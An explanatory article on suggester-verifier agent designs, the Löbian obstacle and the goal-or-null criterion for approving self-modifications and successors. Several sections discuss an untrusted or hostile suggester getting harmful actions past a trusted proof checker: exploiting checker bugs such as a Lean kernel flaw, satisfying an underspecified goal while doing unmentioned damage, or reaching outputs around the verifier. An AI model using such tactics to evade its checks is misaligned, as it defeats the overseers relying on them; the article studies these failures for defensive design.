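# Suggester-verifier agents that act only on a proof of reaching the goal or changing nothing

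## What problem was this design meant to solve?

A suggester-verifier agent is a theoretical design for an artificial agent with two components. The first, which can use any method and which nobody needs to trust, proposes an action together with a mathematical proof about the action's consequences. The second, which is much simpler, checks the proof line by line and allows the action only if every step is valid. In the original version, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the proof must show that the action either reaches the agent's goal or leaves the world undisturbed. A second version, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), requires a proof that compares the action with a default.

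The design came out of a question about self-modification. A machine that can rewrite its own program, or build another machine that will go on acting after it, needs grounds for letting the new agent operate in the world. This new agent is called the *successor*, whether it is a separate machine or the old one with changed code.

### Judging a successor

Most formal models of artificial intelligence leave out this judgement. In the traditional framework, an agent receives observations and outputs actions, and nothing in its environment can change its program. Fallenstein and Soares instead start from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. Future versions of the agent are then ordinary objects whose behaviour has consequences. Deciding to edit the code is an action, just like commanding a robot's arm to move, and leaving the code unchanged also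 amounts to choosing a successor.

An agent should apply the same standard to modifying itself as to building a copy of itself. In the comments on Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Yudkowsky objected to schemes that give self-modification a special rule, such as accepting any rewrite that provably matches the agent's present program. An agent could not use such a rule to build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the copy would be in the environment, where the agent applies its ordinary standards.

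Yudkowsky (2013), announcing the first paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explained why that standard might involve something like proof. A self-improving agent may rewrite itself many times, and if each rewrite carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the risk compounds. At one in a thousand per rewrite, the agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without a catastrophe. Testing on sample problems estimates average performance and leaves some independent risk at each rewrite. A proof depends on its axioms being true, but if they are, using them again adds no new risk. It helps that early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, one of the most predictable environments people have built. Yudkowsky claimed only that the risk need not grow with the number of rewrites, not that the agent would be absolutely safe.

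### Tiling

Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to modify itself regularly but usually leave most of its architecture intact, so its typical successor would be nearly the same agent with some part improved. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent *tiling* if its decision system approves building a highly similar agent with similar goals, which would in turn approve another, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor.

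This is a modest requirement. An agent that cannot approve a copy of itself with a slightly faster sorting routine is unlikely to be able to approve a more ambitious change. It would have to keep its current code permanently or switch to a design that works by different standards, in which case its reasons for trusting its old standards would no longer apply.

Fallenstein's 2012 post isolates the difficulty in a game. The player starts with a score of one. An opponent shows the player the source code of a program, and the player may take the winnings and stop, double the score and go on, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, that program makes the next round's move in the player's place, after the opponent has shown it a new program. The opponent will cause self-destruction if there is any way to. The player should therefore double only on a program that never self-destructs,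 and that doubles only on programs that never self-destruct, and so on without end.

A natural strategy is to double whenever one can prove the offered program safe, and otherwise to take the winnings. If the opponent offers a program that follows exactly this strategy and reasons from the same axioms, the obvious argument for accepting it fails, even though it ought to be the easiest program in the game to accept.

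### Approval without prediction

A player could avoid the difficulty by working out in advance every move the offered program will make, but that would defeat the purpose. An agent that can calculate all of its successor's actions already knows everything the successor would have contributed, so the successor is not smarter in any useful sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification techniques could establish that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general that runs an entire war has to come up with things that the people who appointed it did not foresee.

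The *Vingean principle* is the requirement that an agent approve its successor without predicting the successor's exact actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. People often meet this requirement when they build things. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, and concluded from this that it would try to win, and do so competently, even though they did not know what moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that confidence about the result of a game can rise even as confidence about the next move falls.

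At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, Yudkowsky turned the principle into a rule about formulas, under which the successor's actions and sensor readings may appear only within the scope of quantifiers such as "for every action". The parent may establish that every action the successor takes will have a certain property, but it may not rely on a list of what the successor will do in each situation.

A counting argument supports the rule. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states, so the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of bits. A parent with time to check a million cases could verify a successor only if the successor's sensor readings, its actions and the relevant states of the world together came to about twenty bits. A parent that checks case by case can therefore verify only successors exponentially smaller than itself, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

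### Proofs about proofs

The exact statement of the problem refers to a *formal theory* T, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules for drawing conclusions. Examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A *proof* in T is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A short program can check such a list mechanically. T ⊢ φ means that T contains a proof of the formula φ.

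Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, which one can code as numbers, so a theory T that can express statements about numbers can also express statements about its own proofs. The formula □φ, read "φ is provable", abbreviates the statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T. This is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove, whereas T ⊢ φ is a statement about T made from outside T.

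The agent also needs a *goal*, G, which is a condition on outcomes that either holds or fails, such as "the button gets pressed". Its *action criterion* is what must be proved about an action before the agent takes it. Ignoring the exception for actions that change nothing, a simple criterion would be that the agent takes action b only given a proof in T of b → G, "if the agent takes action b, then G holds".

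Suppose such an agent considers building a successor that uses the same theory and the same criterion. By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish that

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

This respects the Vingean principle, since it mentions no action in particular. But the parent does not care about proofs for their own sake. It cares about G, and what it needs is

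for every action b, if the successor takes b, then G.

To get from the first statement to the second, the parent must be able to conclude b → G from □(b → G). The general permission to make such steps is the *soundness schema* for T, a set of statements with one member for each formula φ:

□φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true").

The parent does not need the schema when it has a particular proof. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a forum post about an early talk by Yudkowsky, pointed out that the parent can verify any given proof its successor finds. It can check the proof line by line and accept the conclusion. But it lacks the same assurance about every possible proof at once, and it needs that assurance because it has to decide before the successor has found any proofs.

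Here a result of the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. Löb's theorem applies to any theory T with mechanically checkable axioms that includes Peano arithmetic:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for formulas φ that it can already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the false statement 0 = 1. In that case, □φ → φ means that T contains no proof of a contradiction, and a theory that proves this about itself must also prove 0 = 1.

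If a parent and its successor both reason in the same consistent theory T, the parent cannot in general infer "this action will reach the goal" from "my successor will have proved that this action reaches the goal". Adding T's soundness schema (for each statement, the axiom that if T proves it, then it is true) to T gives a stronger theory, which can prove T sound but cannot prove its own soundness. A theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema proves every statement, including that a disastrous action reaches the goal.

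Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. It explains why the player in Fallenstein's game takes the winnings when offered a copy of itself. The player can see that the copy will double only on programs that T proves safe, but it cannot conclude in T that those programs are safe.

The obstacle is frustrating because human designers readily use the argument that the agent is forbidden to use. Fallenstein and Soares defend their own architecture on the grounds that it departs from its default only when T proves the departure at least as good, which should satisfy anyone who believes T's theorems. They wanted the agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument, but an agent working inside T cannot do so. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Under that limit,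 an agent could still have successors, but each would have to rely on less mathematics than its parent did.

### From a talk to a research agenda

Yudkowsky presented the problem at the Singularity Summit in 2011, but commenters on *AI reflection problem* traced it to the SL4 mailing list, where Wei Dai had proposed a solution about seven years earlier. One commenter objected that an agent using that solution would judge actions on the assumption that its own theory was consistent, and could reproduce its theorem prover but not the decision rule that had let it do so. Fallenstein posted the game in August 2012. The post's first proof of a way around the problem contained an error, and Fallenstein posted a second attempt the same month.

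Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their approach with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Christiano then devised a different approach that replaced proof with probabilities, and Yudkowsky reported on it in March 2013. MIRI (2013) scheduled the next workshop for 3–24 April and invited eight more participants for its first part, including Fallenstein. The draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, about 20,000 words long, came out in June with a warning that it was unreviewed and might contain mathematical errors.

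Fallenstein and Soares presented the second form of the suggester-verifier design, recast in terms of expected utility, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Quebec City in August 2014. Their research agenda then made reasoning about smarter successors one of four topics in reliable agent design. On 15 January 2015, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a survey of that topic, the fourth of six reports that set out the agenda.

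Nobody involved offered the formalism as a plan for a working machine. Announcing the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and that first-order logic, which the paper uses, is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. The defence was an analogy with chess. Being able to describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from being able to build Deep Blue, but anyone who can't describe even that is confused about the game.

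One commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and asked why anyone should study this one rather than, say, the Chinese economy, which is also a powerful system that improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that a definite formalism lets people say precisely what it fails to do. For example, the separation of suggester from verifier does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. That is a fair reason to start with some definite model, but it does not address the commenter's point that this one is unlikely to be right. Fallenstein and Soares came closer to addressing it a year later, when they argued that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, whatever its faults as a description of the physical world. They also pointed to a system by Christiano and others that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle. It suffered,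 in almost the same form, from a paradox already known in the proof-based systems, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its next version to do it.

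## How do the suggester and the verifier divide the work?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write Σ for the suggester and Δ for the verifier. Only Δ controls the agent's motors, meaning the parts that affect the outside world.

### One decision, step by step

The simple action criterion described above asked for a proof that an action reaches the goal G. The full criterion has a second way to pass. The *null outcome*, written ∅, covers the outcomes in which the agent does not reach the goal but has not disturbed anything that matters. With ∨ standing for "or", the *goal-or-null criterion* lets the agent take an action b only given

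T ⊢ b → (∅ ∨ G),

a proof in T that if the agent takes b, the outcome will be ∅ or G. This is a *threshold criterion*, because it tests b against a fixed standard and never asks whether some other action would do better.

A single decision then goes as follows.

1. Σ picks an action b and looks for a proof of b → (∅ ∨ G). It may use exhaustive search, a neural network or luck.
2. Σ writes b and the proof into a sealed buffer, a stretch of memory that leads only to Δ. Σ must not be able to alter the contents once checking begins, or it could swap in a different action at the last moment.
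3. Δ checks the proof line by line. It also confirms that the last line is b → (∅ ∨ G), for the same b that is in the buffer.
4. If everything is in order, Δ sends b to the motors. If it finds a bad line, the wrong conclusion or an empty buffer when time runs out, it sends nothing and the world stays as it was.

The last step assumes that sending nothing leads to ∅. This is easy to arrange for a program that edits memory, but a car moving at speed can crash if the agent steering it sends nothing. Fallenstein and Soares's version has a default action at this step, which can be "do nothing" but need not be.

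In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) write that version as a three-line program: run the suggester to get a command and a proof, output the command if the verifier accepts the proof, and otherwise output the default. In a real agent, nearly all the complexity would be in the first line. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) explain why finding proofs tends to take more complex software than checking them. By the results of Gödel and Turing, no theorem prover of limited size can handle every kind of theorem, so developers keep adding special methods, and provers become large, ugly and hard to trust. A checker can stay small because it doesn't have to find the proof.

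### Two registers

Suppose an agent controls two memory registers that both hold 0. Its goal G is for them to hold two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Reaching G pays $20. The null outcome ∅ is that both registers still hold 0, which pays nothing. Any other pair of numbers costs $1,000. The theory T contains ordinary arithmetic and an axiom about the environment: if the agent carries out write(m, n), the first register ends up holding m and the second n.

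Σ proposes write(2, 6). It may have solved the equation x² − 8x + 12 = 0, whose roots are 2 and 6, or it may have tried pairs at random. The proof looks the same either way:

1. write(2, 6) → the registers hold 2 and 6 (environment axiom)
2. 2 + 6 = 8 (arithmetic)
3. 2 × 6 = 12 (arithmetic)
4. write(2, 6) → G (from lines 1 to 3 and the definition of G)
5. write(2, 6) → (∅ ∨ G) (from line 4)

Every line is valid, so Δ releases the action and the agent earns $20.

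On another run, Σ proposes write(3, 5) with a proof that includes the line 3 × 5 = 12. The product is 15, so no rule of arithmetic yields that line. Δ stops there and the registers stay at 0, so the mistake costs nothing instead of the $1,000 that acting on it would have cost.

Δ judges an action only by the proof that comes with it. If Σ proposes write(6, 2), which is a correct answer, but makes an error in the proof, Δ rejects the proposal and the agent misses out on $20. If Σ attaches the valid proof about write(2, 6) to write(3, 5), Δ rejects that too, because the proof's conclusion is about a different action.

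On a third run, Σ finds no complete proof before the time limit. The buffer is empty or holds part of a proof, so the registers again stay at 0. Fallenstein and Soares's suggester returns an explicit error value in this case, which has the same effect as an invalid proof.

With these payoffs, Σ can be far less reliable when Δ checks its suggestions. An agent that acted on every suggestion without checking would break even only if about 98% of them were right (1,000 out of 1,020). With Δ, a Σ that produces a correct answer and a valid proof once in a hundred attempts earns an average of 20 cents per attempt and never incurs the $1,000 loss, provided that the axioms are true and the machine works.

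The action write(0, 0) also passes the check, because it provably leaves both registers at 0 and so leads to ∅. In a single decision like this one, the ∅ clause is unnecessary, since the agent could just as well decline to act. It matters when the action is building another agent, which may itself find nothing to do.

### What anyone has to prove about Σ

Σ may be full of bugs, or its author may want the agent to fail. The designers need to prove only one thing about it, which is that it cannot reach the motors except through Δ. Given that, they can read off from Δ's code that

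for every action b, if the agent takes b, then □(b → (∅ ∨ G)).

This statement does not depend on how Σ works. If T's theorems are true, every action the verifier approves ends in G or ∅, and if it approves none, the outcome is ∅. At worst, a bad Σ leaves the agent with a null outcome when a better suggester would have reached the goal.

Despite this strong guarantee, Σ still chooses which action to propose when several have valid proofs, and it may choose maliciously. Here that is harmless, because write(2, 6) and write(6, 2) are equally good. But suppose the machine had a third register that held something valuable, and the definition of G didn't mention it. An action that wrote 2 and 6 and also erased the third register would provably reach G, so Δ would allow it. G therefore has to be acceptable in every way it could come true, including ways that only a hostile suggester would think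 of. Σ can also withhold good proposals, and Δ can't make it offer them.

The condition on Σ also requires more than it seems to. A running program uses power, heats its chip and takes time. "Cannot reach the motors except through Δ" has to rule out every way such effects could change the outcome, so it is partly a claim about physics. It is still a much weaker claim than "Σ gives good advice", and it need not become harder to establish as Σ becomes more intelligent, unless Σ uses that intelligence to find a way around Δ.

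Computer security had a similar arrangement well before 2013. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a host computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The source must supply a proof that the program obeys a predefined safety policy, and the host checks the proof quickly, without cryptography or outside help. In the system that Appel and colleagues built on this idea, the policy is that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. The goal-or-null criterion is stricter because Σ has to prove what state the world will be in afterwards, while a program can satisfy a memory policy and still compute the wrong answer.

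### What the guarantee still rests on

The guarantee depends on Δ, the axioms about the environment, the hardware, and the statements of G and ∅, so people have to trust all of these, though they don't have to trust Σ.

Δ is the easiest of these to make reliable, because it can be short. To find out how short, Appel and colleagues built the smallest useful checker they could for machine code on the Sparc processor. Everything a user had to trust came to under 2,700 lines. The equivalent parts of various Java systems, which also run programs from strangers, took between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. The first browsers that ran Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate the checker would still contain about one such bug, but it is short enough for a person to read all of it to look for mistakes.

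A single bug in a proof checker matters a great deal when whoever supplies the proofs is looking for it. Lean is a widely used program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and everything else in it relies on a small component called the kernel. In a release note of 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted, and therefore a proof of any statement. Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on implementing the suggester-verifier design, discovered the bug. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light because Lean's kernel accepted an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Kumar had published. The conjecture is a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and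 adding one if it is odd.

The usual way of entering proofs would have caught the error, and only someone who sent material directly to the kernel could reach the bug. An honest user might never have run into it. A suggester that optimises for getting its proposals accepted is more likely to, because an invalid proof that passes works as well as a valid one and may be easier to find. In the register game, such a proof would get write(3, 5) accepted. Two independent checkers are safer than one because a bad proof has to pass both. Kumar's example also passed a second checker by exploiting an unrelated bug in it, but only in a version that was about a week out of date.

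Even a perfect checker can accept a proof of a falsehood if the axioms are bad. Appel and colleagues show that one careless declaration can count as a proof of every formula, including false ones. They therefore let the untrusted party supply the proof and any intermediate definitions it needs, but never the axioms or the statement of the theorem.

Axioms can also be consistent but false, which is harder to notice. Suppose the second register is only two bits wide. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so the register drops the first digit and stores 10, which is 2. The registers now hold 2 and 2, and the agent loses $1,000 on an action with a valid proof. The false axiom is that a register ends up holding whatever the agent writes to it. Real processors do arithmetic with this kind of wraparound, so an accurate description of one has to include it. Such descriptions are long. Appel and colleagues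 set out their logic and the theorem to prove in 1,865 lines, of which 1,465 describe the Sparc's instructions and only 105 define "safe", and this covers only a subset of one processor. An agent that acts outside a computer would need axioms covering everything its actions might affect.

Hardware can break even when the axioms correctly describe its intended behavior. If a cosmic ray flips the last bit of the 2 after the agent has written it, the registers hold 3 and 6. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and interference from other agents as reasons why an attempt to install a successor's program might fail. Its first proof assumes that the installation is certain to work, and a second instead includes the chance of failure in the expected payoff. The goal-or-null criterion as stated above does not allow that adjustment. If the axioms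 allow for bit flips, nobody can prove that write(2, 6) leads to ∅ or G, and Δ will never approve it. If they leave bit flips out, Δ approves the action based on axioms that are very slightly false. Allowing probabilities, which seems the natural remedy, undermines the division between Σ and Δ.

The statements of G and ∅ are probably the hardest to get right. If G left out the product, write(3, 5) would pass with a valid proof and cost $1,000. If ∅ required only that the first register stay unchanged, write(0, 9) would pass. As Appel and colleagues put it, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The problem was worse for agents in general. Kumar and Fallenstein considered proofs about AI systems premature because the specifications were still unclear.

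Outside a toy example, ∅ may not be the simpler of the two. Air moves and electricity gets used even when the agent sits still, so if ∅ requires an identical world, not even inaction achieves it. A looser definition has to specify which changes matter, and Σ is free to cause any change the definition omits.

### Proofs from people nobody trusts

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the division with a thought experiment in which untrusted humans do Σ's job and are paid for supplying proofs. These people may be greedy, hostile, or far more intelligent than Δ, which is only a checking program. Δ does not have to work out how they think, because a proof that passes the check is equally good whoever wrote it.

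In the register game, the agent could offer a dollar for each accepted proposal. If it paid for any proposal that meets the goal-or-null criterion, people could collect the dollar by submitting write(0, 0), which changes nothing. It should pay only for a proof of b → G, so that people earn money exactly when they are useful. Someone who wants to do harm can submit write(3, 5) repeatedly, but the agent won't act on it without a proof that it meets the criterion.

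Using humans as the suggester clearly shows that Δ can be much less intelligent than the source of its ideas. It also makes the isolation condition look more demanding, because a person who can type on the machine could change the registers without a proof. The arrangement is safe only if the humans have no way to affect the registers except through Δ.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, extends the division to any system that modifies itself. A proposer, which may be a human, a language model or a search procedure, offers a change with evidence for it, and a small trusted gate checks the evidence. Amin traces the pattern to LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s, and argues that it is now practical because checkers work at scale and language models can write both the modifications and the proofs.

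One of Amin's examples is a running system in which a program can change the interpreter that executes it. One proposed change makes the interpreter multiply when a number appears where a function should be, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a Lean-checked proof that everything that worked before still works the same way, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No such proof exists for it, so the gate rejects it before it affects the running system. This standard is narrower than the goal-or-null criterion because it protects existing behaviour without requiring progress towards a goal, but under both, a rejected proposal changes nothing.

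### A successor with its own suggester

An agent can use the same division when it builds a successor with suggester Σ′ and verifier Δ′. The parent's Σ proposes building the successor and must supply a proof that doing so leads to ∅ or G. The proof needs to establish that Σ′ can reach the motors only through Δ′ and that Δ′ checks proofs correctly, but it does not need to analyse how Σ′ produces its suggestions.

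This lets the successor be smarter than its parent. A parent that finds number pairs by trial and error can build a successor that finds them with a neural network whose workings nobody can explain, and the proof about the successor barely changes. The parent never predicts what Σ′ will propose, so it respects the Vingean principle. Soares points out that, in the version with a default policy, the successor need not use precisely the same architecture as the parent. The parent only has to prove that the successor acts only on its default or on a proof that something else is better.

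The price is that the parent has proved nothing about whether Σ′ is any good. Σ′ may be worse than the suggester it replaces, and a successor whose suggester never produces a single valid proof is still acceptable under the goal-or-null criterion. By reading the successor's design, the parent can establish two facts:

- for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b → (∅ ∨ G));
- if the successor takes no action, then ∅.

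The second fact covers the case where the successor Σ′ never finds anything to do. The parent has to account for this case because it cannot predict whether Σ′ will succeed.

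## Why must an unchanged world count as an acceptable result?

The goal-or-null criterion needs its ∅ clause because an agent may build another agent, and the builder usually cannot rule out that the new agent will find nothing to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked through this problem in their 2013 paper. The derivation below refers to a child, a parent that might build it, and a grandparent that might build the parent, because "successor" is ambiguous with three generations. All three agents reason in the same theory T, and each makes one decision.

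Suppose a floodgate is stuck half open, and the goal G is for it to end up closed. Next to it are a hundred unlabelled levers and a wiring diagram. Some levers may close the gate, while others open it fully and flood the valley. The parent has searched the diagram and cannot prove that any particular lever closes the gate, but it could build a child with a better suggester. If nobody pulls a lever, the gate stays half open, which counts as ∅.

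### A child that insists on the goal

Suppose the child follows the strict rule, so it takes an action b only if it has a proof in T of b → G, where b in the formula is short for "the child takes action b". The parent wants to establish what will happen if it builds this child, so in the lines below it reasons on the assumption that the child exists.

1. For every b, b → □(b → G). Whatever the child does, T contains a proof that doing it reaches the goal. The parent gets this from the child's code, which offers no other route to the motors.
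2. For every b, □(b → G) → (b → G). If T contains such a proof, then the conclusion of the proof is true.
3. For every b, b → (b → G). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. For every b, b → G. Line 3 contains the same condition twice, and once is enough. Whichever lever the child pulls, the gate closes.

Only line 2 assumes that the child's theory is sound. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, so everything after that line depends on the parent justifying the assumption some other way. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that this restriction is odd because a machine whose assistant reports a proof still has to check every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

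Even with line 2 granted, the parent has not shown that building the child will close the gate. Line 4 only covers what happens if the child acts. It also holds for a child that searches the diagram until time runs out and pulls nothing, because then "the child takes action b" is false for every b. To prove G, the parent would also need the premise that the child takes some action. It has no grounds to assume this, since it could not find a suitable lever itself and does not know whether the child will.

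The parent can, however, prove what happens if the child fails to find one:

5. If the child takes no action, then ∅. The gate stays where it was.
6. If the parent builds the child, then ∅ ∨ G. Either the child acts, and line 4 gives G, or it does not, and line 5 gives ∅.

The parent does not need to know whether the child will act, because logically the child must either act or not act. Fallenstein and Soares split their argument into the same two cases. The successor either carries out its default action or has a proof that some other action is at least as good.

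So a parent that requires G cannot approve this child, but a parent that accepts ∅ ∨ G can. Accepting ∅ allows for the parent not knowing whether the child will act. It does not solve the problem with line 2, which concerns whether the child's proofs are true. If the child used a weaker theory that T could prove sound, line 2 would follow, but the parent would still need to accept ∅.

### Why the weakening stops

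This is not yet tiling, because the parent follows a laxer rule than the child. If every builder needed a laxer rule than the agent it built, an agent with a long line of descendants would have to start with a very lax rule. The grandparent's case shows that not every builder needs a laxer rule.

The parent now follows the goal-or-null criterion. Let c mean "the parent takes action c", where c might be pulling a lever or building a child. The grandparent assumes that the parent exists, then reasons much as before.

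7. For every c, c → □(c → (∅ ∨ G)). Whatever the parent does, T contains a proof that it leads to ∅ or G.
8. For every c, c → (∅ ∨ G). This uses the soundness step again, in the same way as lines 2 to 4.
9. If the parent takes no action, then ∅.
10. If the grandparent builds the parent, then ∅ ∨ (∅ ∨ G). Either the parent does nothing, or it does something that leads to ∅ or G.
11. If the grandparent builds the parent, then ∅ ∨ G.

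At the floodgate, the parent may do nothing, or it may build a child that does nothing. The gate stays half open in both cases, and the second idle agent makes no difference. Listing ∅ twice is the same as listing it once, so line 10 simplifies to line 11.

The grandparent has now proved what the goal-or-null criterion requires, so it can use the same criterion as the parent. So can the grandparent's own builder and every earlier builder. The child can adopt it too and still take every action it could before, since any proof of b → G needs only one more line to become a proof of b → (∅ ∨ G). Every agent then follows the same rule and can approve the agent it builds, provided that the soundness step holds each time.

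The same reasoning shows why no stricter rule would work. Suppose all the agents demand a proof that an action leads to some condition X. A parent can establish that its child's actions lead to X and that the child's inaction leads to ∅, so it can prove ∅ ∨ X. To satisfy its own rule, the parent must derive X from this, which in general it can do only if ∅ counts as a case of X. This fails for X = G, because a half-open gate is not closed, but works for X = ∅ ∨ G. Any other rule that works this way and accepts the goal must also accept ∅, so it must be at least as lax as goal-or-null.

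Many laxer rules would also let an agent approve copies of itself. Every successor satisfies the laxest rule, "anything may happen", but that rule protects nobody. An agent's ability to approve its copies is therefore not evidence that its rule is good. Goal-or-null is interesting because it is the strictest rule that accepts the goal and carries over from child to parent, and it still excludes a flooded valley.

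The step from line 10 to line 11 also requires ∅ to mean the same thing both times. Building a machine changes the world, even if the machine then does nothing. If ∅ allowed for one abandoned machine beside the gate but not two, the grandparent would be left with "one idle machine, or two idle machines, or G", which would not simplify to the rule it started with. The designers have to define ∅ so that it covers whatever any number of idle descendants might leave behind. In the register game, for instance, the child's program has to go somewhere other than the two registers. Having each agent overwrite itself with its successor would keep the number of machines at one, but the overwritten program would still have to count as something that doesn't matter.

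### An "or" inside the proof

The summary "reach the goal or do nothing" is ambiguous. On the null-action reading, an agent may take an action if it is the null action, which sends nothing to the motors, or if T proves that it leads to G. On the null-outcome reading, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use, T has to prove that the action leads to an outcome in ∅ or G.

The choice between the two readings hardly matters for an agent that only pulls levers. Under both, it may pull a lever that provably closes the gate, or do nothing. The null-outcome reading also allows it to pull a lever that provably isn't connected to anything, but it gains nothing by doing so.

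The null-action reading forbids the parent from building the child. Building a machine requires the parent to use its motors, so it is not the null action, and the parent cannot prove that building the child reaches G, because the child may find nothing. The null-outcome reading permits building the child, because line 6 is the theorem it requires.

The "or" has to be inside the statement that T proves. It doesn't help to replace the null action with a provably null outcome, so that the agent may act if T proves b → ∅ or if T proves b → G, because T can prove "A or B" without proving either one. Similarly, we can prove that an enormous number is prime or not prime without knowing which. The parent can prove that building the child leads to ∅ or G, but it cannot prove that the child will fail or that it will succeed.

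Hibbard (2014) gives the stricter version of the rule, without ∅, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents as acting only on a proof that the action implies the goal, with each agent in a sequence proving that the creation of its successor implies the goal. Taken literally, this would stop the parent at the floodgate from building anything. Hibbard then points out that each successor would need a weaker theory than its parent. Omitting ∅ does not affect this point, which follows from the soundness step.

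In some special cases, a parent can prove that its child will succeed. Suppose the diagram guarantees that at least one of the hundred levers closes the gate, and that the child can prove or disprove in a minute that any given lever does. Then a child that works through the levers in turn must find one that works within a hundred minutes, and the parent can prove this without knowing which lever it will be. Or the parent may already have a proof that lever 41 closes the gate and store it in the child's memory as a fallback. In both cases, given the soundness step, building the child provably reaches G, so even the strict rule would allow it.

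But the parent must then prove something about the child's suggester, either that its search is exhaustive and fast enough or that it will fall back on the stored answer. The design was meant to make such proofs unnecessary. A parent that required them could not use a suggester that works by insight, or by a neural network that nobody can analyse, unless it added a search that was already certain to work. And where the parent already has a proof about lever 41, it can pull the lever itself, and with a yes-or-no goal it has no reason to build a child that might do better. The strict rule would therefore permit successors mainly in cases where the parent has little need for them.

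### Reasoning about a lever without naming it

The derivation respects the Vingean principle because the parent reasons about an arbitrary action b rather than the particular lever the child will pull, much as a geometry proof about an arbitrary triangle applies to all triangles. Whatever b is, its command must have passed through the verifier, so a proof about b exists.

The argument is about one place in the child's program that every action has to go through, so it needn't get longer as levers are added. Lines 1 to 6 would be the same for a million levers as for a hundred.

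A child with sensors makes this harder, because it will act on information that the parent does not have. Suppose lever 41 closes the gate when the water is low and opens it when the water is high. The parent does not know what the water level will be when the child acts, and no proof about lever 41 alone would work at both levels. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let the child use its sensor reading s as an extra premise, so that it takes b only given a proof of

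(s ∧ b) → (∅ ∨ G),

where ∧ stands for "and". The parent can now reason about an arbitrary reading together with an arbitrary action. Whatever the gauge shows and whatever the child does, T contains a proof that the two together lead to ∅ or G. If the proof is right and the gauge is accurate, the outcome is ∅ or G.

The accuracy of the gauge is a new assumption. The parent has to know that the child will believe the water is low only when it is low. For one gauge this is just a fact about the gauge, but checking every combination of readings on a machine with many sensors would take time exponential in the number of sensors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to reason, in general, that the child's beliefs about its sensors match the world. They needed set theory to express this, and each ancestor then needed a stronger set theory than the agent it was judging. Reasoning about an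 arbitrary action is easier, since the parent only has to read the child's code.

Soares includes observations in the statement from the start, so the parent proves its condition on the child's actions for every observation and every action.

### One rule for levers and agents

The rule has no special clause for building agents. "If the agent pulls lever 41, then ∅ or G" and "if the agent builds this child, then ∅ or G" have the same form, and the verifier tests both in the same way, without needing to define or recognise an agent. The suggester has to supply the details of each proof, which means tracing a wire to the gate for the lever, and going through the child's program and covering whatever the child might do to the gate for the child.

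A single rule is convenient because many actions fall somewhere in between. An agent might switch on a machine somebody else built, or give a better tool to a machine that is already running. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of someone who wants a road to a certain city and attaches stronger arms to lift the paving stones. One can describe this as improving oneself, or as building a creature with the same goals and stronger arms and then being replaced by it. The rule applies either way, so nobody has to decide which description is right.

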